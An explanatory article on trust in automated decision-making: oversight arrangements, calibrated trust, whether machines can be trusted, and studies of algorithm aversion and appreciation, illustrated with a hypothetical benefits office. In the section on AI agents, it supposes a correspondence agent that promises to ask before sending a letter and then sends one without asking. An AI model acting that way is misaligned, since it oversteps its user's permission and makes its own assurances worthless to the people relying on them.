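# Trust in Automated Decisions and the Conditions for Delegating Them to Machines

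## What delegating a decision to a machine involves

An automated decision is one that a machine makes, or in practice determines, with little or no human judgement. For example, lenders use software to score loan applicants, cars brake without the driver's input, and software agents built on language models rewrite code while the programmer does something else. Delegating a decision means letting the machine decide or act without first checking its output case by case. The practice is much older than present-day artificial intelligence (AI). Ships' crews and pilots were leaving decisions to navigation systems and autopilots decades ago, and much of the vocabulary for discussing delegation comes from research on such equipment.

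Delegating a decision to a machine saves time and labour, but it also exposes people to the machine's mistakes, often people who had no say in the delegation. Standards bodies, lawmakers and researchers have therefore tried to set out the conditions for delegation, usually as a list of properties the system should have, such as accuracy, explainability and freedom from bias. Whether each property is really a necessary condition depends on what exactly a person delegates and what role trust plays in delegating it.

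### An invented benefits office

A hypothetical city office receives 10,000 applications for a benefit each year, of which 500 warrant an investigation. The office runs a system that reads every application and flags the suspicious ones. It catches 400 of the 500 and wrongly flags 950 of the other 9,500.

| | Warrants investigation | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
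| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Four measures describe this result:

- The base rate is the share of cases in which the thing looked for is really present: 500 of 10,000, or 5%.
- Recall is the share of true cases that the system catches: 400 of 500, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 400 of 1,350, or 29.6%.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the system wrongly flags: 950 of 9,500, or 10%.

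Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 950 mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of innocent applicants who are flagged, which is one in ten. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is only about three in ten, because innocent applicants outnumber the others nineteen to one and so receive about seven in ten of the flags.

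### Who decides

The office can connect a flag to an investigation in three ways. The system can advise, so that a caseworker reads the flagged file and decides whether to investigate. It can decide subject to intervention, so that a flag opens an investigation unless a caseworker cancels it. Or it can decide alone, with nobody in a position to stop an individual case.

Engineers speak of a human in, on or out of the loop. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a paper on setting up AI coding agents to run without step-by-step prompts, applies these terms to such agents. A person in the loop approves every consequential action before it runs. A person on the loop watches alerts or a dashboard and steps in on exceptions. When the person is out of the loop, the agent acts alone with occasional guidance. In the public collection of set-ups that the paper examines, 36% include human approval,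 mostly for actions that are destructive or financial, or that reach live systems or the outside world.

Describing a person as in or on the loop leaves unclear what their presence changes. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead use a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate if no decision comes out, and at most a switch if the decision goes through anyway. They point to an influential older scale of automation, on which the computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six gives the human a limited time to veto. These are consecutive steps on the scale, but the human's silence blocks the action at level five and allows it at level six. When the only caseworker falls ill, the benefits office opens no investigations under the advisory arrangement and all 1,350 under the veto arrangement.

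People can also exercise control before or after the decision. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to interrupt, as Baum and Laux note, but a person may have set its sensitivity beforehand. Someone who reads the logs every week can correct the system's later decisions, though not the ones already in effect. The same car may require the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, choose its route unless the driver overrides it, and brake on its own, so the form of control has to be chosen separately for each decision.

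The benefits office also mixes arrangements, though less visibly. If a caseworker reads every flagged file before anything happens, the system only advises on those files and the caseworker decides. But nobody reads the 8,650 unflagged applications, so the system alone decides not to investigate them, and it is wrong in 100 cases.

Even on flagged files, a person may be involved in name only. Someone who must click "approve" on each case, and does so without judging it, oversees nothing. Baum and Laux think a well-prepared person who can intervene, but whose approval is not required, may protect people better. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) judges oversight by whether the person has the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest an output. An attentive person can still be swayed. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI suggestions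 influenced what people wrote and the opinions they expressed, although they kept the final say. The definition of an automated decision therefore includes outcomes that a machine determines "in practice", so an office whose caseworkers confirm every flag has automated the decision, whatever its written procedure.

### Delegating before, adopting after

Letting a machine act is a different choice from accepting an answer it has already given. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed both choices in the same people, in trivia tournaments where 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents. On one type of question, anybody could buzz in and answer at once, and a wrong answer shut the whole team out. An AI teammate could buzz without asking unless the team had muted it beforehand. Leaving it unmuted was delegation, because the players had to decide before they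 knew what the AI would answer. The other type of question involved adoption. The players first agreed on their own answer, then saw two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then settled on a final one.

Teams that muted an AI still saw its suggestions on the second type of question, so they could refuse to delegate to an agent and still consult it. In one game, an AI heard the opening of a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and buzzed in with Willy Wonka, at 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI for the rest of the game. A team can consistently mute such an agent and still read its later suggestions, because a bad suggestion does little harm when a competent person can reject it.

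*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes delegating as a second-order decision, a decision about how to decide. People often make it before any particular case arises, to spare themselves effort later. Delegating therefore calls for different evidence from accepting a single output. A caseworker who accepts a flag can consult the applicant's file. The manager who orders that flags open investigations automatically has only general knowledge of the system, such as its 80% recall and 29.6% precision. If that knowledge is wrong, nobody will be checking individual cases to discover the error.

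### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. A person takes a risk only by acting on this willingness, which in the model happens when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. The model concerns parties that seem to act by their own will, and philosophers dispute whether a machine can be such a party or whether people can only rely on it.

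Lee and See applied the idea to machines in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*. They treat trust as an attitude that precedes any intention to act, whereas Mayer and his co-authors treat it as a willingness. Both papers distinguish trust from reliance, the observable act of following or using a system's output, whatever the person feels about it.

Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system, and of the organisation behind it, that make trust in it deserved. Mayer and colleagues break it down into ability, benevolence (wanting to do the truster good) and integrity (keeping to principles the truster accepts), and they insist that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without saying what for. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) build their account of AI on the same point in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They hold that trusting a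 system means believing it will keep a particular contract, stated or implied. The benefits system might deserve trust to find most of the cases worth investigating, but it does not deserve trust to single out only those cases.

Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each occur without the others. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew trusted and relied on an automated navigation system that had malfunctioned. They did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust can also fail to produce reliance. An operator who trusts the automation, deservedly or not, may intend to use it but have no time to engage it. Reliance, in turn, requires neither trust nor trustworthiness. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to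 Appropriate Reliance* that people may have to rely on a system in which they have little trust. A caseworker ordered to investigate every flag must do so, and would act the same way if the flags were random.

How often people follow a system is poor evidence that they trust it, and a survey showing that they trust it is no evidence that their trust is justified.

### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how trustworthy the system is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, which leads people to misuse the system. They call trust that falls short of those capabilities distrust, which leads people not to use a capable system. In single decisions, trust and trustworthiness can match or differ in four combinations.

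| | The person follows it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The output is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The output is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

People with well-calibrated trust follow a system's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. In trivia tournaments, Gor and colleagues found both kinds of error: teams missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with a correct one from an AI, and in 1.7% of cases they dropped a correct answer for a wrong one. Raees and Papangelis observe that a low error count does not prove good judgement, because somebody who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will usually be right without ever having told good advice from bad. Lee and See therefore ask that trust, besides being correct on average, change noticeably when the system's capability does and apply to particular functions and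 situations rather than to the system as a whole.

A caseworker who treats all 1,350 flags as findings over-relies on the system in 950 cases, while one who ignores them all misses 400 good leads. Calibrated trust here means treating a flag as a three-in-ten chance that something is wrong, which is enough to justify opening the file but not to presume guilt.

Full delegation removes the right-hand column of the table because nobody can reject an output. Right and wrong outputs both take effect, so calibration has to happen earlier, in the choice of what to delegate. The office could let the system clear unflagged applications, where it is right in 8,550 of 8,650 cases (98.8%), and have people decide the flagged ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of the 100 missed cases.

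Calibration also requires that someone can tell which outputs were right. Benk and Sokol think researchers have taken this assumption too far. They argue that it suits well-defined problems but fails where the goals are unsettled or the truth cannot be established. The benefits office has a milder version of this problem. It learns which flags were right by investigating them, but it does not investigate unflagged applications, so a real office would not know that it had missed 100.

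### What a precondition claims

A precondition of delegation is a property without which delegation is unjustified, however good everything else may be. One sound example of justified delegation without the property shows that it is not a precondition. A sufficient condition justifies delegation by itself, so a single case of unjustified delegation with the property shows that it is not sufficient. Many properties are necessary but not sufficient. Oversight, for example, requires a person who is in a position to intervene, but Baum and Laux stress that the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to do so.

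Other features only make people more willing to accept a system. Lee and See report research in which people more readily accepted software whose manner resembled their own. A computer that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, while more tentative wording tended to appeal to submissive users. Such wording can raise trust, but it does not strengthen the case for delegating a decision, because it does not make the output more correct.

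An experiment showing that a property increases trust does not make that property a precondition. People's trust in systems that lack the property does not show that it is unnecessary either, since they may be as mistaken as the crew of the *Royal Majesty*. A precondition must also state the intended use. "The system must be accurate" is too vague without specifying how accurate and for what. A precision of 29.6% may be good enough for a second look at a file but indefensible as grounds for stopping a payment.

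The conditions that standards bodies (among them the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST), lawmakers and researchers usually name are these:

- Accuracy: the system's outputs are right often enough for the intended use.
- Resilience: the system withstands unexpected events or changes, and fails safely where it cannot avoid failure.
- Verification: someone has checked, with evidence, that the system meets its stated requirements.
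- Explainability: an account of how the system reached an output is available.
- Transparency: the people concerned can obtain information about the system, its data, its use and its results.
- Freedom from bias: the system's outputs are not distorted, in particular against some groups of people.
- Ethics: the decision is one that people may rightly leave to a machine.
- Policy: rules settle who may delegate what, and who must answer for a decision and put it right.

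Some of these conditions describe the machine and others describe what people do around it, and one kind can be met without the other. An untested system may well be accurate, but the office that runs it has no grounds for saying so.

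## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Standards bodies and lawmakers publish conditions for "trustworthy AI", a phrase that assumes a machine can deserve trust. Some philosophers hold that people can trust one another, and perhaps institutions, but can only rely on machines, as they rely on a bridge. The dispute is partly about the word "trust", but it also affects who owes what to whom when a delegated decision turns out badly. On these philosophers' view, a machine cannot owe anyone the explanation, and perhaps amends, that a person owes after betraying someone's trust.

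### Being let down and being disappointed

Most of the literature starts from a distinction that Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). In her view, trusting people means relying on their goodwill, while merely relying on them means counting on something else, such as their habits, their fears or their wish for profit. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. People can also keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. After someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers may still have to buy there, counting on new security guards to frighten off anyone else who might try it.

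Baier defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or lack of goodwill. She describes it as a three-part relation in which one person trusts another with something valued, usually leaving them some discretion in how to look after it. That discretion has limits, so a babysitter who decides to repaint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if they meant well.

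Many writers after Baier treated the possibility of betrayal as what distinguishes trust from reliance. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that Baier herself wrote, more mildly, that the trusting can be betrayed "or at least let down". Her wording suits most delegated decisions better. A caseworker who forgets to read a file has let the applicant down, but "betrayal" would be too strong a word.

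### The category-mistake argument

A category mistake applies to one kind of thing a term that makes sense only of another kind. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, finds one in the 2019 guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI, which ask that the technology itself be trustworthy, along with the people and organisations around it. His argument runs as follows:

1. Trust, as opposed to reliance, requires a trustee who acts out of goodwill towards the truster or who can bear responsibility for failing them.
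2. Machines have no goodwill and cannot bear responsibility.
3. So people can rely on machines but cannot trust them.

Ryan grants that machines meet several of the usual requirements for trust. People can be confident in an AI system, it can be competent, and they can be vulnerable to what it does. These are enough for what he calls the rational account, which treats trust as only a prediction and ignores motives. He rejects that account with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which an employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but they would hardly call him trustworthy. Ryan also draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who expects competent people with the same evidence to agree on how reliable someone is, but not on whether to trust them. The parties to a peace treaty, for instance, may trust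 people with a poor record.

On the second premise, Ryan argues that goodwill requires a trustee who cares that somebody is counting on them, and that a programmed imitation of an emotion is not enough. Responsibility, he argues, requires a trustee whom others can appropriately blame. He limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, and excluded general systems as speculative. Today's AI agents do a much wider range of work, but that alone does not give them goodwill or make them responsible.

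In *Trustworthy AI*, Slosser, Aasa and Olsen (2023) reach the same conclusion about automated public administration, calling talk of trustworthy machines "a definitional non-starter".

### Trust without goodwill

The goodwill half of the first premise is easier to attack than the responsibility half. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, cites O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional, without expecting goodwill. Most theorists have since dropped Baier's emphasis on goodwill. Katherine Hawley, for example, holds that trusting people means taking them to have a commitment and relying on them to meet it. Her account keeps the responsibility half, because people can answer for breaking a commitment.

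Jacovi and colleagues define trust without reference to motives, as a belief that the system will keep a contract. The trust is warranted if the system's ability to keep the contract causes it. To test this, they propose measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring trust again. Suppose the manager of the benefits office trusts the system to find 80% of the cases worth investigating, and the share it finds then falls to 40%, or 200 of 500. If the manager's confidence stays the same because it rested on a well-designed dashboard, it was unwarranted even when the system performed well.

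Ryan could reply that this repeats the rational account of trust. Jacovi and colleagues prefer the word "trust" because people attribute intentions to AI, yet they agree that AI has no real intent, so on Ryan's view they have described a common error. But their test is useful whatever the attitude is called, because a manager who calls it "reliance" still needs to know whether it is based on the system's performance or on the dashboard.

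In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill argues for more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy, rather than more trust in general. Her example of misplaced trust is the people who placed their savings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff. "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim," she says. By that standard, a campaign to raise public trust in AI achieves nothing worthwhile unless the systems deserve it.

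Nguyen argues that people can trust objects that are plainly not persons, as climbers trust a rope and walkers trust the ground. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but does not trust it, because they test every step. When trusted ground gives way, people feel something sharper than disappointment. They had made the ground part of their own activity, so Nguyen compares the feeling to the betrayal they feel when their own memory or hands fail them.

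Nguyen presents the unquestioning attitude as a second form of trust, alongside trust in agents, and does not claim that anyone can morally criticise a rope. Ryan's conclusion therefore still holds for the kind of trust that involves blame. But when an office delegates decisions to a machine, one danger is that it stops questioning the system altogether, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did. An office can stop checking individual cases and still question the system, for instance by investigating a random sample of unflagged applications every month.

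### Obligations without a mind

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, challenge the second premise. They argue that being trustworthy means having a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and that an artefact's obligations come from its functions. Some functions come from the designer's intentions and others from the artefact's history. For example, knives still exist partly because earlier knives benefited their users by cutting things.

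The two sources can conflict. In one example, a cancer-detecting AI cannot recognise the simplest tumours because of a design flaw. It works as designed, but systems of its kind exist because they find tumours. It therefore fails an obligation and is less trustworthy than a rival that finds them. This judgement does not depend on whether either system has a will or a character.

Simion and Kelp also offer a rationale for the usual lists of conditions, which tend to lack one. A property belongs on the list for a particular system if the system needs it to fulfil its functional obligations. This test is harder to apply to a public office than to a clinic. A fraud-detection system may stay in use because it saves the office money, regardless of how it affects applicants, and it is unclear whose benefit then determines its function. Simion and Kelp also apply the same kind of norm to hearts and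 washing machines, and nobody blames a heart for failing. Their account therefore shows that a machine can fall short of a standard, but not that it can be held responsible for doing so.

Four philosophers published comments on Kelp and Simion's account, and Kelp and Simion have replied. One comment, *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), requires both that the technology be reliable and that the other agents involved be trustworthy.

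### Trusting the people behind the machine

Ryan has no objection to trusting the people who build and run AI. Users of eBay rely on its website and algorithms, he says, but they trust the company to protect them from scams. Slosser and colleagues apply the idea to a public office, where a citizen trusts a caseworker, or the institution, to decide on a benefit. A machine may do some or all of the deciding in their name, but the caseworker or institution remains responsible.

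In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Al argues against applying the concept of trust to AI systems, but acknowledges the objection that if people can trust institutions and animals, which are not human either, they can trust AI systems too. Institutions are the closer comparison, but unlike an AI system, an institution can make a promise, pay compensation and change its staff.

People who trust a machine's makers still need to judge the machine itself. Nguyen points out that climbers deciding whether to use an old rope learn little from the manufacturer's good intentions, because the decision depends on how that particular rope has aged. Similarly, an honest supplier may have sold the benefits office a system that no longer suits the applications the office receives. Nguyen adds that the builders of machine-learning systems often do not understand their inner workings, so trust in the builders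 is a weaker reason to rely on the system than trust in a manufacturer is to rely on a rope.

### A clock, a lift, a doctor and an agent

An alarm clock that fails to ring can, on Ryan's view, only disappoint its owner, whereas a friend who forgets a promised wake-up call has let the owner down. In Nguyen's sense, an owner who sets one alarm and falls asleep without another thought trusts the clock, while an anxious owner who sets three alarms merely relies on them. Simion and Kelp can say that the clock failed in its function, but nobody in the debate thinks the owner should blame it.

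Ryan gives a lift that is out of order as one example of mere disappointment. But if a lift drops with people inside, and its owner and engineers had skipped the maintenance, the passengers can rightly resent them. The passengers depended on those people without having met them or thought about the cable. Like the clock, the lift is not an agent, but other people had undertaken to keep it safe.

When a doctor uses a diagnostic system, the patient trusts the doctor and the doctor relies on the system. If the system misses a tumour, a doctor who knew how well it performed on similar patients and when to double-check its results may have done nothing wrong, but one who never asked has let the patient down. If the system had a flaw like the one Simion and Kelp imagine, its maker also bears some responsibility. Patients bear the risk of the system's mistakes but can seldom judge it themselves.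 Jacovi and colleagues note that an expert's opinion can give non-experts grounds for trust, but that the expert may not be vulnerable to the system's decisions.

An AI agent that writes as though it had intentions is a harder case. Suppose an agent that handles someone's correspondence writes that it will ask before sending anything, then sends a letter without asking. If a person had written that first message, it would have been a promise. Ryan discusses a similar case from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines a driverless car with a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light on the way to hospital. Tavani would feel let down, but concedes that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, because the robot's code left it no alternative. That excuse fits an agent built on a language model less well, since nobody wrote a rule telling it to send the letter. The agent also resembles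 Baier's babysitter, because it did more than its user entrusted to it. Nguyen allows that even accounts that reserve trust for agents might extend to complex technology, if people can attribute some form of agency to it.

An agent that says it will ask before sending a letter, then sends it without asking, cannot take responsibility for the failure. It cannot compensate anyone, and an apology from it would be more text like the assurance it broke. Its statement that it will ask first is evidence of what it will do, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often such statements have proved true. A user who mistakes the statement for a promise may turn off a control that would have stopped the letter, such as a setting that blocks sending without approval.

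### Whether trust is the right aim

Benk and Sokol argue that the concern with trust hinders alignment between humans and AI, which they see as a process in which both work out the goals and uncertainties of a decision together. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in fog as a thunderstorm approaches. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to believe the tool, but knowing this is almost no help in judging whether the decision was good.

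They point out that accepting a recommendation is only one way to handle uncertainty. The hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear or turned back. They have doubts about applying calibrated trust outside well-defined problems, as researchers now do in medicine, law enforcement and personal advice. Calibration also treats the user's goals as fixed, but a system's advice can change what the user wants and therefore how the advice should be judged.

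The best answer is that the hiker trusted the tool to do more than its contract covered. That contract, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, included the length of the path but not shelter. A hiker who had asked what the tool could be trusted to do would have noticed the gap, so the example counts against vague trust more than against trust in general. Benk and Sokol accept that trust is not irrelevant, which is a milder position than their title suggests. Their alternative, a system that helps people choose their goals, also requires trust, because it can mislead people more deeply than a system that recommends a path. Their point about changing goals is harder to answer, because users cannot tell from a contract agreed beforehand whether using the system will change what they count as success.

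At the benefits office, whether an application warrants an investigation is a fairly well-defined question. The system's 80% recall has no bearing on the less well-defined question of whether staff should spend their time on investigations at all, rather than on finding people who never claim what they are due.

### Who is wronged and who must answer

Suppose the office automatically opens an investigation whenever the system raises a flag, and an innocent applicant waits months for a payment as a result. A manager who says that the system betrayed the office's trust makes the office sound like a fellow victim. One of Ryan's main objections to calling AI trustworthy is that it diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use AI. He argues that when an AI decision harms someone, those people have breached the trust by failing to put adequate procedures in place. He rejects the reply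 that learning systems are too independent for anyone to bear responsibility for them.

In this case the system performed as its contract specified, and the office knew that it would flag about 950 innocent applicants a year. The office may still have wronged those applicants by delaying their payments based on flags that are right three times in ten. The applicants never agreed to the contract and may not know that the system exists. They dealt with the office, so the office must answer to them. If the supplier had overstated the system's recall, the office would have its own complaint against the supplier, but the applicants should not have to wait for the outcome.

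Nguyen, Simion and Kelp could accept all of this and still speak of trust in machines, since none of their accounts requires the machine to take the blame. Some delegations also don't need anyone to answer for them. Someone who relies on an alarm clock and oversleeps took the risk alone and has nobody to answer to. But an office that delegates decisions about other people puts the risk on them, so someone at the office must be able to answer for each decision and correct any mistake, however well the machine has performed.

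## What makes people trust and use automated decisions

People form attitudes towards the machines they use, whether or not a machine can deserve trust in the full sense, and those attitudes affect what they delegate. Psychologists and engineers have studied where these attitudes come from, often in experiments where people choose between a machine's judgement and their own or someone else's.

### Two models of trust in machines

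Lee and See sort the information on which people base their trust into three kinds. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it does it. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it. The three correspond to the ability, integrity and benevolence that Mayer and colleagues look for in a person. At the benefits office, the 80% recall is information about performance, the factors that the system weighs are about process, and whether the supplier designed it to correct mistakes or to cut spending is about purpose.

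In a 2015 review of experiments on automation, Hoff and Bashir divide trust into three kinds by its source. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, risk and the person's confidence in their own skill. Learned trust comes from what the person knows of the system, by reputation or from experience, so it is the only kind that can vary with the quality of a particular system.

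Before people have seen a system work, their general readiness to trust automation (dispositional trust) can make a large difference to how accurate they expect it to be. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 US adults to predict an AI's accuracy on several tasks. Predicted accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of readiness to trust automation. Everyone was given the same AI, so its quality does not explain these differences.

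### How much performance counts

In a 2011 meta-analysis, Hancock and colleagues pooled the results of many studies of trust in robots. They found that a robot's performance, particularly its reliability, influenced trust more than anything else they examined.

Newer meta-analyses still find that performance matters, among other factors. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 results from over 119,000 people. How readily people accepted an AI depended significantly on its capability, but also on its role, the range of its expertise and how human it seemed. Acceptance is broader than trust, so this finding does not overturn the 2011 result.

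Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average, by 0.21 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, a person rating the alternative would give a higher rating than a person rating the AI about 56% of the time. Reactions varied with the domain and with the label researchers gave the AI. Zehnle and colleagues argue that the aversion is changing rapidly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. An average across two decades of experiments is therefore a poor guide to how people will respond to a particular system today.

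### Losing confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes five studies, with 2,367 participants in total, that tested whether people would rather bet on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. Algorithms usually forecast better than people do. In a meta-analysis the paper cites, covering 136 studies on human health and behaviour, they did 10% better on average.

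In the first study, 361 people played the part of admissions officers at a business school. They used details from real past students' applications to predict each student's percentile in the class, and a statistical model made the same predictions from the same details. The researchers divided the participants at random into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned how accurate they were, another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The choice covered all ten students and came before any of the forecasts, so it was a decision about whether to delegate.

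In five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen a model make forecasts had less confidence in it and chose it less often than those who had not. This was true even of people who had seen it outperform a human, as it did in all five studies. Pride in one's own judgement cannot fully explain the result, because the same result appeared when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts. The researchers conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, drivers who lose 20 minutes by changing route will usually excuse their own mistake, but may stop using a satnav that made the same one.

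Caseworkers at the benefits office are likely to react this way because seven in ten of the system's flags are wrong. A caseworker who gives up on the flags after a bad week and opens files at random will find a case worth investigating 5% of the time instead of 30%. The wrong flags are a reason to abandon the system only if the caseworker has a better way of choosing files.

A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. An office could therefore increase its staff's use of a system by giving them some control over it, whether or not their changes improved the results.

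### Preferring an algorithm's advice

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the person's actual weight. It was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm that had combined their guesses.

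They measured how far each participant moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have revised the guess to 152 in the first case and to 149 in the second. Even the algorithm's advice received too little weight, because according to earlier research a person should give about 0.5 to the advice of a single stranger, and an average of 415 guesses deserves more.

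People also preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's when they forecast the popularity of songs and predicted whom a stranger would find attractive. Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and those researchers expected people to prefer human advice. The preference for the algorithm was weaker when participants had to choose between its estimate and their own. In a sample from national security, professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

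These results are easier to reconcile with the earlier ones than the names "aversion" and "appreciation" suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier studies who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human. People may start out favouring an algorithm and change their minds when they see it make mistakes. But in a 1999 study of logic problems that Logg and colleagues cite, people still preferred the computer's arguments after seeing it err.

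### When people prefer the machine

Trust also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, proposes that people prefer AI to a human when they think the AI is more capable and the decision does not require attention to the individual. Otherwise, they prefer the human, as co-author Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI*. The researchers collected more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants and had coders rate each setting on both conditions. Lu's business school, MIT Sloan (2025), gives stock forecasting as a case where people readily turn to AI, and skin cancer diagnosis as one where they may want a doctor even if the AI is more accurate.

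The second condition may be less strict than this suggests. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed data from a well-known paper on resistance to medical AI. Patients preferred a human provider only when the human and the AI had equally good records. When they knew the AI had done better, they clearly preferred it, even though people usually want personal attention in medicine.

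The manager and the applicants at the benefits office could react to the same system in opposite ways. To the manager, the task is finding patterns in 10,000 files, which satisfies both conditions if the system is good at it. An applicant whose income fell because of an unusual illness may think a person ought to read their case.

### Expert players and their AI teammates

Most of these experiments gave lay people an unfamiliar task for less than an hour. In the trivia tournaments described earlier, Gor and colleagues instead observed experts doing a familiar task over 24 matches. The 23 players formed nine teams and drafted their AI teammates from a pool of 16 agents, whose accuracy ranged from about 30% to 80%. The players knew the agents only by nicknames and had to learn which were good by watching them.

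The researchers recorded 387 delegation decisions, one for each response to a buzzer question, and 1,440 adoption decisions. Players muted an AI about 150 times. Teams were less likely to mute an agent that had recently been accurate, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their agents active. Together, the teams captured 79% of the gain available to someone who knew every answer in advance. But they muted an agent too late 73% of the time, often after it had already lost them points, and at the best moment only 9% of the time. When they muted too early, they were almost ten questions early on average, in a round of twenty.

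On the questions where players could see the AI's answers before deciding, the teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for players alone and 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI teammate. Teams also got better at judging between their AI teammates. When the two disagreed, teams picked the correct one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end.

The overall error rates were 3.9% for under-reliance and 1.7% for over-reliance, but players did badly when their team's first answer was wrong, one AI gave the same wrong answer, and the other gave the correct one. Teams in this situation failed to switch 64.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% when neither AI had given the team's wrong answer. The exact rate is uncertain because there were only 31 such cases, but the 20 failures among them make up about half of all the under-reliance in the tournaments. Teams that had been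 confident in their first answer failed to switch in 17 of 21 cases.

Teams also made the opposite error, abandoning a correct answer, more often when neither AI agreed with it. They did so in 8 of 62 such cases.

Agreement is often good evidence that an answer is right. In the cases the researchers analysed, teams were always right when they adopted an answer that both AIs agreed on, but the analysis included only cases where somebody had proposed a correct answer. An AI's agreement with a person is weaker evidence when the two make the same kinds of mistakes. Players also tended to pick explanations that contained quotation marks, although the quotation marks had little to do with whether the answer was right.

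Trivia differs from office work. The accuracy figures are also dated, because the agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed. The players' reaction to agreement is less likely to be dated, since it depends on how people treat support for their existing beliefs. A caseworker who already suspects an applicant and then sees an automated flag may find it hard to take the applicant's explanation seriously.

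### Carrying beliefs from one task to another

A general-purpose AI may be excellent at one task and poor at the next, so experience with the first can mislead users about the second. Biswas and colleagues tested this by giving 240 participants three tasks each with the same simulated assistant. The researchers set its accuracy at 30% for finding grammatical errors, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures, and varied the order of the tasks. In each of ten rounds per task, for a total of 7,200 decisions, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then learned the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

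Participants carried their beliefs about the system's accuracy from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher someone's estimate was at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues regard this as irrational because they think users should start afresh with each unrelated task. That standard seems too strict, because a system that does one task well may well be good at another, and participants could not know that the researchers had set each accuracy separately. Carrying beliefs over still misleads people when a system's abilities are as uneven as they were here.

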